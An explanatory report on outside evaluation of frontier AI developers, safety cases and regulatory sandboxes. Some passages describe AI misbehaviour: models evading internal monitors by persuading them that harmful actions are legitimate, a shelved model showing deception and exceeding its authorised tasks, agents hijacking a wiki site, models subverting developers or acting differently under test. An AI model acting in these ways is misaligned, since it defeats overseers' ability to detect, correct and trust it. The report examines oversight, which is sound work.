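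METR found a similar weakness in Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic argued that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes METR's review of 20 October. METR accepted the conclusion but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and little of it to safeguards or alignment training. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. For instance, Anthropic had used a benchmark of concealment as a proxy for whether a model could evade its internal monitors. The benchmark did not cover other methods of evasion, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, a method seen in later incidents.

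A weak argument for a correct conclusion is still a problem, because the company may reuse the argument for its next model. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, that protection shrinks as models improve.

The parts of a safety case can also depend on each other. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces four claims that OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, to examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the fourth claim is false, the third loses much of its value, because finding no attempts is weak evidence when the company could not have seen them. Test awareness weakens the second claim in much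 the same way.

Other industries have had longer to work out who should check such arguments. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, the UK required offshore operators to write safety cases. The regulator must accept an operator's case before production can begin, and independent specialists verify the equipment the case relies on. Engineers also have shared standards for some failure rates. For continuous operation, the strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. AI developers have not agreed on a comparable failure rate for a monitor, or on how to measure one when the model may behave differently under test.

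Outside review does not guarantee that a safety case is sound. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and an independent adviser had helped prepare it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious design hazards, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record must be safe. AI developers could make the same mistake about a model family that has caused no disaster so far.

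### The decision to release, and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

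OpenAI tested a finished product, disliked the result and gave up a planned launch, which is what a safety framework should achieve. This is good evidence that internal rules can constrain a company, especially since commercial pressure is presumably strongest in decisions of this kind.

It is harder to tell how strictly the rules constrain companies in general. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay may have done it fairly little harm. The decision also came after a summer of embarrassing incidents, when another would have been especially damaging. The public hears more easily about models a company holds back than about those that narrowly passed, or passed after someone reinterpreted the standard. A company could shelve one model in good faith and be lenient with the next, and outsiders without the scores could not tell.

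Shelving a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for involving outsiders earlier, partly because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, whereas outside testers usually receive the final version.

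Incidents ought to feed back into the next safety case, but that also depends on disclosure. Outsiders cannot use an incident they don't know about to challenge a claim that models behave well in practice. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, recounts that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had done so. In the week of 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

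### What outside assessors may see and publish

Until recently, an outside assessor typically tested a nearly finished model under a confidentiality agreement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Such assessors could still be useful. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss, it retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside reviewers had no power over the release decision, but they improved the evidence for it by persuading OpenAI to change parts of that experiment.

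The arrangements of autumn 2026 go further. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six people have company computers, workspace and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. As 春夏冬 explains, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of model architecture. It regards architecture as dangerous to leak and rarely relevant to risk. METR must also keep the team separate from its other staff.

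Leaks are a reasonable concern because attackers also target assessors. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for accessing public models, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic divides its assessors into three tiers. It decides what assessors in the lowest tier see and must approve what they publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories. METR is in the top tier, with the same publication rights as the middle tier and much wider access. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage in METR's reports falls into a redactable category. METR can state publicly what access it actually had.

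A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower assignment than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and identify those OpenAI refused.

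| Assessor and host | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Its own analysis, without Anthropic's approval but subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
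| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), then probably its monitors | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar faults | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

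Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. It will still give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access to that committee.

That committee matters because none of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company dealt with safety concerns, so an assessor's findings can at least reach people with that power. The committee's independence from the business is open to dispute. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, only two of the Foundation's 11 board members do not also sit on the company's board.

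Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. This judgement seems fair, and the terms are clearly better than those of 2025.

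METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work but accept free computing. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also assesses its models. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, according to 春夏冬, but neither exists yet.

Timing may limit assessors as much as redaction does. METR's two reviews of the August risk report appeared about 14 and 16 weeks after 15 July, the date of the models they covered. They could improve the next risk report, but they came too late to influence what Anthropic did with those models over the summer. OpenAI's right to request delays could lengthen such gaps. Delay is sometimes justified, for example when a report describes a security hole that engineers are still fixing. Assessors could affect a release without publishing anything if they finished beforehand and gave their findings to someone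 with authority over it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessment "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions.

### Whether staff can speak freely

Employees often know important things that documents omit, such as which test everyone distrusts or which warning a manager ignored. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is more formal. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

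There is a decent argument for confirmation, since one engineer's recollection may be wrong. Pre-approval is harder to defend because it removes much of the benefit of having many potential witnesses. Suppose five employees know about a problem and each has an independent 30% chance of telling an assessor. The assessor hears about it with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If only one of the five has approval and the others stay silent, the probability is 30%. If all five may speak but fear reduces each one's chance to 10%, it is 41%. (The percentages are invented, and real colleagues influence each other.)

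OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, made that fear more plausible. It fired them around the beginning of October 2026, six weeks before it announced the four agreements. The company told The Wall Street Journal that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to Nolan, they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

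The researchers dispute this account. The Associated Press reported that they accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

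Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company must be able to punish someone who leaks the design of its security systems, even to a well-meaning recipient, but it could also discourage awkward conversations by calling them leaks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on X that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who go to private third parties. Bullock thought this was probably the right rule and reserved judgment on the firings.

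Regardless of who was right, employees who cannot tell which conversations would get them fired will tend to avoid all the doubtful ones. OpenAI could reduce this chilling effect by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an assessor and promising not to punish them for doing so. Adding METR and Transluce to the law's list of protected recipients would do more, because the company could not withdraw that protection.

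### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The reasoning is that a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, so someone acting for the public should see the same information. The comparison is reasonable as a description of where METR sits and how much it sees.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. In the United States, federal examiners can examine all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years in prison. The examiners' agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and, in serious cases, remove its executives. METR can ask questions and publish the answers under an agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily.

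Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the comparison misleading to the point of dishonesty. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is not independent, because its staff have close social ties, which METR acknowledges, to people at AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, that free computing from developers is a form of payment, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement if METR becomes troublesome. The terms Anthropic published after Gyges wrote this in September do not resolve the last objection.

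Some of the other objections are weaker. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it should survive without any one developer's free computing. Six people can examine a specific claim in depth, as METR's reviews show, even though they cannot watch a company of thousands. The social ties are a real problem, since friends may give each other the benefit of the doubt without noticing. METR's published criticisms suggest that the ties have not silenced it, but we cannot tell from them what a more distant assessor would have written.

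Whether an outside assessor takes money from the companies it examines matters less than whether those companies can withhold it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, is funded mostly by fees that those banks must pay regardless of what its examiners find. An AI developer, however, can decline to renew an assessor's contract if it dislikes the report.

METR is freer to publish its findings than a US bank examiner, whose reports are confidential. Even the bank may not publish its own report. But METR relies on publicity because it cannot give orders, so a redaction limits it more than it would limit a bank examiner, whose agency can act on a secret finding. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. It has gained much more access since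 then without gaining more authority.

Legal powers would not be enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had the authority to act, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had seen problems and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Anthropic aims to finish a proposal on government support for embedded assessors by 15 December 2026, covering who pays for them, what they can see and how they stay independent. A legal right of access would prevent a developer from shutting out assessors whose findings it disliked, even if that right gave them no power over releases.

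## Regulatory sandboxes: how they work and what they have achieved

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product, often on real customers, under outside supervision. Unlike in METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the outsider is a public authority, and it keeps its legal powers during the test. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, set up the first sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since copied it. The European Union now requires its member states to have sandboxes for AI. Economists have measured how the British sandbox affected the companies in it, but there is much less evidence on whether it, or any other sandbox, made products safer.

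### Sandboxes, testbeds, waivers and pilots

Suppose a start-up has written software that looks for skin cancer in photographs that patients send in, but the law requires a doctor to examine every patient in person. The start-up could take its software to a testbed, a facility for technical trials, and run it on thousands of old photographs with known diagnoses. This would show how often the software is right but would not solve the legal problem. A waiver would solve that problem by lifting the rule for this company, with or without a test. A guidance service would explain what the rule means and whether the software breaks it. A hospital could also run a pilot project, using the software in one clinic to decide whether to buy it.

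A regulatory sandbox can include all of these, but the regulator and the company also agree in advance on a supervised test with a time limit and safeguards, and the regulator learns the results. This lets the regulator learn about the rule as well as the software. For example, the test could show whether requiring doctors to examine patients in person catches things a photograph misses or only delays treatment.

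In practice, sandboxes are not clearly distinct from guidance services or waiver systems. Norway's data protection authority runs an AI sandbox that grants no exemptions, which makes it close to a guidance service. The SANDBOX Act, proposed in the United States, is mostly a system of waivers.

### From application to exit in the British sandbox

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) divides the FCA's process into application, selection, testing and exit. The FCA admitted firms in groups, with two test periods a year. By July 2019, 375 firms had applied and it had accepted 118, a little under a third. Applicants had to show that their product was genuinely innovative, that it would benefit British consumers and that they needed the regulator's help. They also needed a developed test plan, with criteria for judging the result, and a way to protect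 customers and remedy any harm if the test went badly.

Each accepted firm got a case officer, who helped design the test and guided the firm through the authorisation paperwork. The firm then offered its product to a limited number of customers and reported regularly to the FCA. After six months it submitted a final report, left the sandbox, and could apply for permanent authorisation.

The safeguards depended on the product. In a 2017 report on the sandbox's first year, the FCA said it had qualified financial advisers check the recommendations of firms testing automated advice. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad had to guarantee the transfers and refund any money lost in transit. The FCA also kept its ordinary power to restrict or withdraw a firm's authorisation, so it could end a test that was going wrong.

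Keeping the test small protects customers but limits what the regulator can learn. If a fault harms one customer in 10,000 and 500 people take part, there is about a 5% chance that anyone in the test will be harmed. A test that harms no one is therefore decent evidence against common faults but very weak evidence against rare ones.

### What the British sandbox did for firms

Cornelli and colleagues collected data on how much money sandbox firms raised from investors between the start of 2014 and the middle of 2019. Firms entered the sandbox in five rounds, so the researchers compared the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered with the change over the same period at firms that would enter later. The FCA had picked firms it found promising, so a comparison with firms outside the sandbox would have been skewed by differences in quality. Comparing only firms that the FCA eventually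 accepted removes much of that difference.

Firms raised 15% more capital in the two years after entry, or about $700,000. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms, so a firm with a 10% chance in a given quarter would have a 15% chance after entering. Cornelli and colleagues found almost the same increase in capital raised when they compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never took part.

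Differences among firms and investors suggest why firms raised more money. The gains were larger for small and young firms, and more of the extra money came from foreign investors and investors new to the firm. These investors know least about a firm, so they benefit most from knowing that a regulator is watching it. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, perhaps because they had less need of a case officer.

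Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive (75% were still operating, against 60% of similar firms outside) and took out more patents. The survival figures are harder to interpret because they compare sandbox firms with firms that the FCA never chose. The FCA's selection could produce this gap even if the sandbox had no effect. For example, if good firms survive 80% of the time and weak ones 40%, then 60% of outside firms survive if half of them are good, and 75% of sandbox firms survive if the FCA selects well enough that seven in eight are good. Matching on age, size and industry would not remove this difference if case officers noticed things that were not in the data.

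The funding result has a similar but smaller weakness. A firm may apply when its product is nearly ready, which is also when investors become interested. Cornelli and colleagues found no link between a firm's date of entry and the characteristics they could observe, but they warn that entry was not random.

Later work casts doubt on the result. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2024) repeated the analysis with methods that let the effect differ between rounds, and found that a single round accounted for the positive result. The overall effect on capital raised was no longer statistically significant. However, they also found signs that other fast-growing companies in the same industry raised more money when a firm entered the sandbox. If so, comparing sandbox firms with those companies would understate the benefit.

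These outcomes all measure firms' success rather than safety. A firm can attract investors, survive and file patents while selling something that harms its customers. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to evaluate the effect on consumers. Evaluating it would require comparing complaints and losses per customer at firms that had been through the sandbox with those at similar firms that had not. It would also help to know how many faults the tests exposed and how many of those the firms fixed before a full launch.

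The investors' reaction might even be a reason for concern. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts, and investors seem to treat acceptance partly as a certificate. That trust is deserved if case officers examine the product closely, but if they mostly help with forms, the sandbox gives investors, and possibly customers, false assurance.

### The EU AI Act's scheme

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have or take part in at least one AI regulatory sandbox, an idea borrowed from financial regulation. A state can comply by setting up its own national sandbox, sharing one with other countries, or joining an existing one that covers it equally well. Participation is voluntary for companies.

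For example, a company developing software to rank job applicants, a use the Act classes as high-risk, can apply to the national authority to join a sandbox. Under Article 58, the authority must answer within three months. Small firms normally pay nothing. The company and the authority then agree a sandbox plan setting out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable of the test. If the plan includes a trial with real employers, the two sides must also agree specific safeguards for the applicants. Because the software handles personal data, the authority must also involve the data protection regulator.

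Suppose the trial shows that the software marks down older applicants. The company must adequately reduce this risk. If it cannot, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently, and must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI.

The authority cannot fine the company for breaking the AI Act during the test, as long as the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection, only if the regulator responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. The company remains liable for any damage to other people, so an applicant harmed by the faulty ranking could still sue where ordinary liability law allows it.

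Removing fines but keeping liability seems sensible. A company that fears a fine has a reason to hide faults from the authority that could impose it, so removing the fine should give the authority a more accurate view of the product. Keeping liability gives the company a financial reason to avoid hurting anyone. The Act gives authorities some discretion in how they apply the law to a project, but no general power to waive rules. A company that wants an exemption will therefore find the EU's sandboxes less attractive than some others.

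At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can use the report when it later has to prove that its product complies with the Act. The bodies that check compliance must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent, but they don't have to presume that the product complies.

Exit reports are confidential by default. The Commission can read one only with the company's agreement, and the public can read it only if the company and the authority both agree. Authorities must also report every year on their sandboxes' progress, incidents, lessons and suggested revisions to the Act, and publish at least a summary. The Commission must take these reports into account only "where appropriate", so it can choose not to act on them.

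A separate article of the Act lets companies test high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox. In *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, Ruschemeier (2025) wonders whether this will draw companies away from sandboxes, because a sandbox obliges them to cooperate with a supervisor. In one of the research articles this editorial introduces, Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes argue that testing outside a sandbox does little to help regulators learn. The 2026 amendment to the Act made such testing available for more kinds of product, so sandboxes probably face more competition from it now.

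### A late start in Europe

The original deadline for national sandboxes was 2 August 2026, and most countries were going to miss it. In August 2025, the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found that only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were building one, four had said they would and 16 had not announced any plans (cited in Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service). These figures add up to 26, one short of the EU's 27 members. There was still only one in operation in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), though some lists add Denmark, whose sandbox began with questions of data protection.

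National governments were only partly to blame, because the Commission had to write detailed rules for the sandboxes and did not publish a draft until December 2025. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, was still commenting on that draft in March, five months before the deadline. Marcelin points out that countries had to design their schemes and recruit and train staff without knowing the final rules.

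The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, then moved the deadline for countries to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The amendment also allows the AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU, though it does not oblige it to. This sandbox would cover AI systems that the AI Office itself supervises. Those are mainly products whose maker also developed the general-purpose model underneath, such as a chatbot from a frontier developer, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, for instance for critical infrastructure and for systems that police forces or courts use. Smaller companies get priority.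 (Whether testing a product in this way would tell the AI Office much about the frontier model inside it is a separate question.)

Spain has produced the only results so far under the EU AI Act's sandbox scheme. It passed a decree for its sandbox in 2023, before the EU finished the Act, and opened the sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, used the experience to publish guidelines on how to comply with the Act, which are also useful to companies outside the sandbox. These results are early and come from only a few systems. The guidelines are evidence that the agency learned enough to give advice, but not that the 12 systems became safer.

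### American and British proposals

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports sandboxes across the United States, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would create a federal sandbox. A company could ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or change a federal regulation that stood in the way of its AI product. It would have to describe the risks to consumers and how it planned to limit them. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, but the company could appeal against a refusal, and the White House office could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

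Cruz argued that rules written before anyone had such products in mind were holding developers back. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the bill would make public safety optional. A ten-year waiver is difficult to defend as an experiment. The FCA's tests took six months, and two years is long enough for several generations of AI models. After ten years, the government has in practice repealed the rule for one company and kept it for the others. The appeal process is also a problem, because it would let an office whose job includes promoting technology overrule the agency that knows the hazard.

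The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. It would let companies test AI products in areas such as health care, transport and professional services under a licence that temporarily changed particular rules. Ministers asked for views on whether the government or the existing regulators should run it. A company that broke the terms of its licence could lose it and be fined, and a successful test could lead to a permanent change in the rule. The government also listed protections that the lab could not relax.

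| Scheme | What a company gets | How long it lasts | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Advice and permission for a limited test | Six months in the early rounds | FCA supervision and safeguards for customers |
| EU AI Act | Advice and protection from fines | As long as suits the project, with possible extensions | Liability for damage and the power to suspend |
| SANDBOX Act (proposal) | A waiver or change of a federal regulation | Two years, renewable up to ten | Regulations outside the waiver |
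| AI Growth Lab (proposal) | A temporary change to particular rules | A limited period set in the licence | Consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property |

The Growth Lab's list is reassuring, but officials will have to decide which rules belong on it. A requirement for a doctor to see the patient can be a safety rule or an obstacle to useful software, and the test is supposed to show which. If officials interpret "safety" broadly, the lab can change very little in medicine, but a narrow interpretation gives patients less protection than the list appears to offer.

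The EU has also moved towards allowing exemptions in regulatory sandboxes generally. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation that Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that by 4 December member states had agreed common principles under which a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The recommendation is not binding and does not change the AI Act's sandbox articles.

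### What regulators have learned

The case for sandboxes as a safety measure depends mostly on the regulator, which usually starts out knowing less about a product than its maker. A supervised test can reduce risk only if the regulator learns something it would otherwise have missed and someone then uses it in a rule, guidance or a decision about the product.

There is some evidence for the first step. Alaassar, Mention and Aas (2020) interviewed regulators who ran sandboxes in five jurisdictions. The regulators reported that they came to better understand the technology's risks and how their own rules got in the way. Macrae and Ansell (2024) observed a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis and concluded that it worked as a place to learn because the regulator admitted how much it did not know, which some officials found uncomfortable. Both studies rely largely on what participants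 said and did inside the scheme, and people who have spent months on a project are likely to feel they learned from it.

Ruschemeier's collection includes case studies of sandboxes in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, none of which had a comprehensive AI law. In countries without such a law, a sandbox can help the government decide what to regulate. All six countries made learning central to their sandbox designs, and Mauritius explicitly adopted learning by doing. But the case studies draw on public documents, and some of the sandboxes were still only planned, so the studies mostly describe what authorities hoped to learn.

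Colombia's sandbox let companies try out AI products that had privacy protections built in from the start. The experience contributed to the country's first official guidelines on AI and data protection, issued in 2024, which call for stronger anonymisation and detailed records of how a system was designed.

Another promising case is the US state of Utah, which in 2024 created an office that can relax state rules for a company during a test and study the results. The office first studied mental health chatbots, and in March 2025 the state passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limits how their suppliers can sell users' data. Utah might have passed a similar law anyway, as other states have been worried about the same products, but the link between the study and the law can be traced, which is not true of most sandboxes.

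The Norwegian data protection authority takes a different approach, which Ruschemeier considers a possible model. It grants no exemptions and gives advice that companies are free to ignore. It picks projects partly for their value to the public and to other organisations, then shares what it learns through reports, seminars and podcasts. None of its reports has clearly recommended prohibiting a product. This may be because it selects worthy projects, or because months of friendly cooperation make it awkward to tell a participant to stop, but we can't tell which from the reports alone.

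### Deregulation, capture and the proposed safeguards

Critics argue that a sandbox is deregulation under a polite name, letting selected firms escape rules that protect the public. They also argue that it encourages regulatory capture, where an authority comes to serve the industry it supervises. Officials in a sandbox work closely with companies and depend on them for information. They may also want the participating firms to succeed, because politicians judge the scheme by those firms' success.

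Brazil's central bank provides some support for both. Lucas Costa dos Anjos and Pablo Leurquin, also in Ruschemeier's collection, studied its sandbox for finance and payments, which grants temporary exemptions. They found it complex and expensive to run. Private companies took most of the initiative, and they worry that supervisors who follow the companies' lead will lose their own expertise. Ruschemeier adds that the scheme helped few start-ups and mostly benefited large, established firms. That is nearly the opposite of what governments say sandboxes are for. It does not prove that the central bank was captured, though, and a bank regulator may have had good reasons to prefer experienced applicants.

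Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, declined to run a sandbox because promoting innovation is not part of its job. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2018 that regulators in a sandbox could end up steering the design of new products. This is the reverse of regulatory capture, but both happen because regulators and firms work too closely together.

The criticism that sandboxes amount to deregulation applies to some schemes much more than to others. It hardly applies to Norway's, which relaxes no rules. It applies in part to the EU's, where companies don't face fines but remain liable. It applies most to the SANDBOX Act, whose main purpose is to suspend rules.

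Regulatory capture is a risk in all of these sandboxes, including Norway's, because it comes from the relationship between regulators and companies and can happen without any exemption from the rules. Competition between countries could make it worse. Marcelin notes that AI companies might choose whichever national sandbox in the EU is least strict, and a government that wants to attract them has a reason to be lenient. As a remedy, Erik Longo, Filippo Bagni and Fabio Seferi propose joint cross-border sandboxes, which would give companies fewer regulators to choose between and let small countries pool their experts.

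Ruschemeier would go further and ban the largest technology companies from sandboxes altogether, arguing that they can afford their own lawyers and would use the scheme to strengthen their position. This is reasonable as competition policy, but it has an obvious drawback for safety because it would keep regulators away from the companies whose products they least understand. The EU has compromised by giving smaller firms priority without banning the others.

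The AI Act already contains several of the safeguards that critics ask for. Selection criteria must be transparent and fair, data protection authorities take part, and the supervisor can stop a test. But Article 57 also requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, which may lead an official who is unsure whether to suspend a promising project to let it continue.

Secrecy seems to be the most serious weakness, because an authority captured by the companies it supervises can publish annual summaries that look much like those of a careful one. The exit reports would show the difference, since they cover which faults came up, what the authority asked for and whether the company did it. An authority could publish these reports with legitimate trade secrets removed. It could also publish how many tests it had suspended and why, which would give the public its first real measure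 of whether a sandbox was protecting people.

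## Pilot zones: trying rules in one place first

A pilot zone is a city or region where a government tries out a policy or technology before deciding whether to adopt it more widely. It applies to a whole area, whereas a regulatory sandbox applies to individual firms. In the earlier example of skin-cancer software, a regulator running a sandbox would supervise the start-up that made the software. With a pilot zone, a health ministry would change the rule on seeing patients in person for every clinic in one city.

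Testing a rule across a whole city could show the ministry things that testing it with one company could not, such as whether the local health office can inspect dozens of suppliers. But residents have less choice about taking part, because it is easier to avoid one start-up's product than to leave a city. American states run unplanned trials of this kind, for instance when each sets its own rules for self-driving cars. China plans its trials centrally and has run hundreds since 1980.

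### From one place to the whole country

Chinese officials describe the process as moving "from point to surface". The Communist Party used it for land reform in the 1940s, when the party was too weak to carry out the reform everywhere at once. The process became a standard method of government in the 1980s and 1990s.

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) describes the usual steps of a policy trial. A central ministry publishes guidelines and chooses provinces, which then choose cities or counties. About 40% of trials let at least some local governments volunteer. Each place publishes its own plan for carrying out the trial. If the central government likes the results, it can add more places, name some of the first ones "demonstration zones" for others to copy, and finally issue a national policy. The average trial lasts a little over two years. When the results disappoint,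 the government usually stops expanding the trial and rarely cancels it openly.

Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies through 3.7 million documents and found that about 80% of new ideas between 2004 and 2020 first appeared in local government. The central government scaled up nearly a quarter of these into national pilots or directives. It therefore has most of its influence later, when it decides which ideas get a formal trial and which trials have succeeded. A ministry may be reluctant to conclude that a trial it launched has failed.

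### China's AI pilot zones

China's Ministry of Science and Technology created the first "national new generation AI innovation and development pilot zone" in Beijing on 20 February 2019. There were 11 zones by March 2020, according to CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), and the ministry planned about 20 by 2023. An appendix to the preprint *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence* lists 18 by November 2021.

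CSET's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020) translates the ministry's rules for the zones. A city applies with a plan, its province reviews the plan, and the ministry consults experts and decides. Applicants need strong universities, good data centres, special funds for AI and, in principle, a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million at the time). An approved city reports to the ministry every year. The ministry assesses the zone "in due course" and offers the practices it favours as examples for the rest of the country.

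These zones exist mainly to expand the AI industry. Suzhou's priorities include industrial robots, and Harbin's include uses of AI in cold regions. None of the 18 summaries of priorities mentions safety. However, under the guidelines, zones should try out policies on data protection and "security management", as well as tax and recruitment. They should also run long-term "social experiments" that record how AI affects people's behaviour, jobs and incomes. Such records could reveal harms that a company would not look for, but a zone could meet its industrial goals without finding out whether any AI system was safe.

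The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a separate set of zones with a similar name, "AI innovation and application" pilot zones, which also have industrial aims. Nanjing Municipal Government's *南京国家人工智能创新应用先导区建设实施方案* (2022), the plan for one of them, set a target of more than 50 billion yuan in core AI revenue by 2025. In 2026 the ministry used these zones to decide where to try out AI ethics reviews.

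### The ethics-review pilot of 2026

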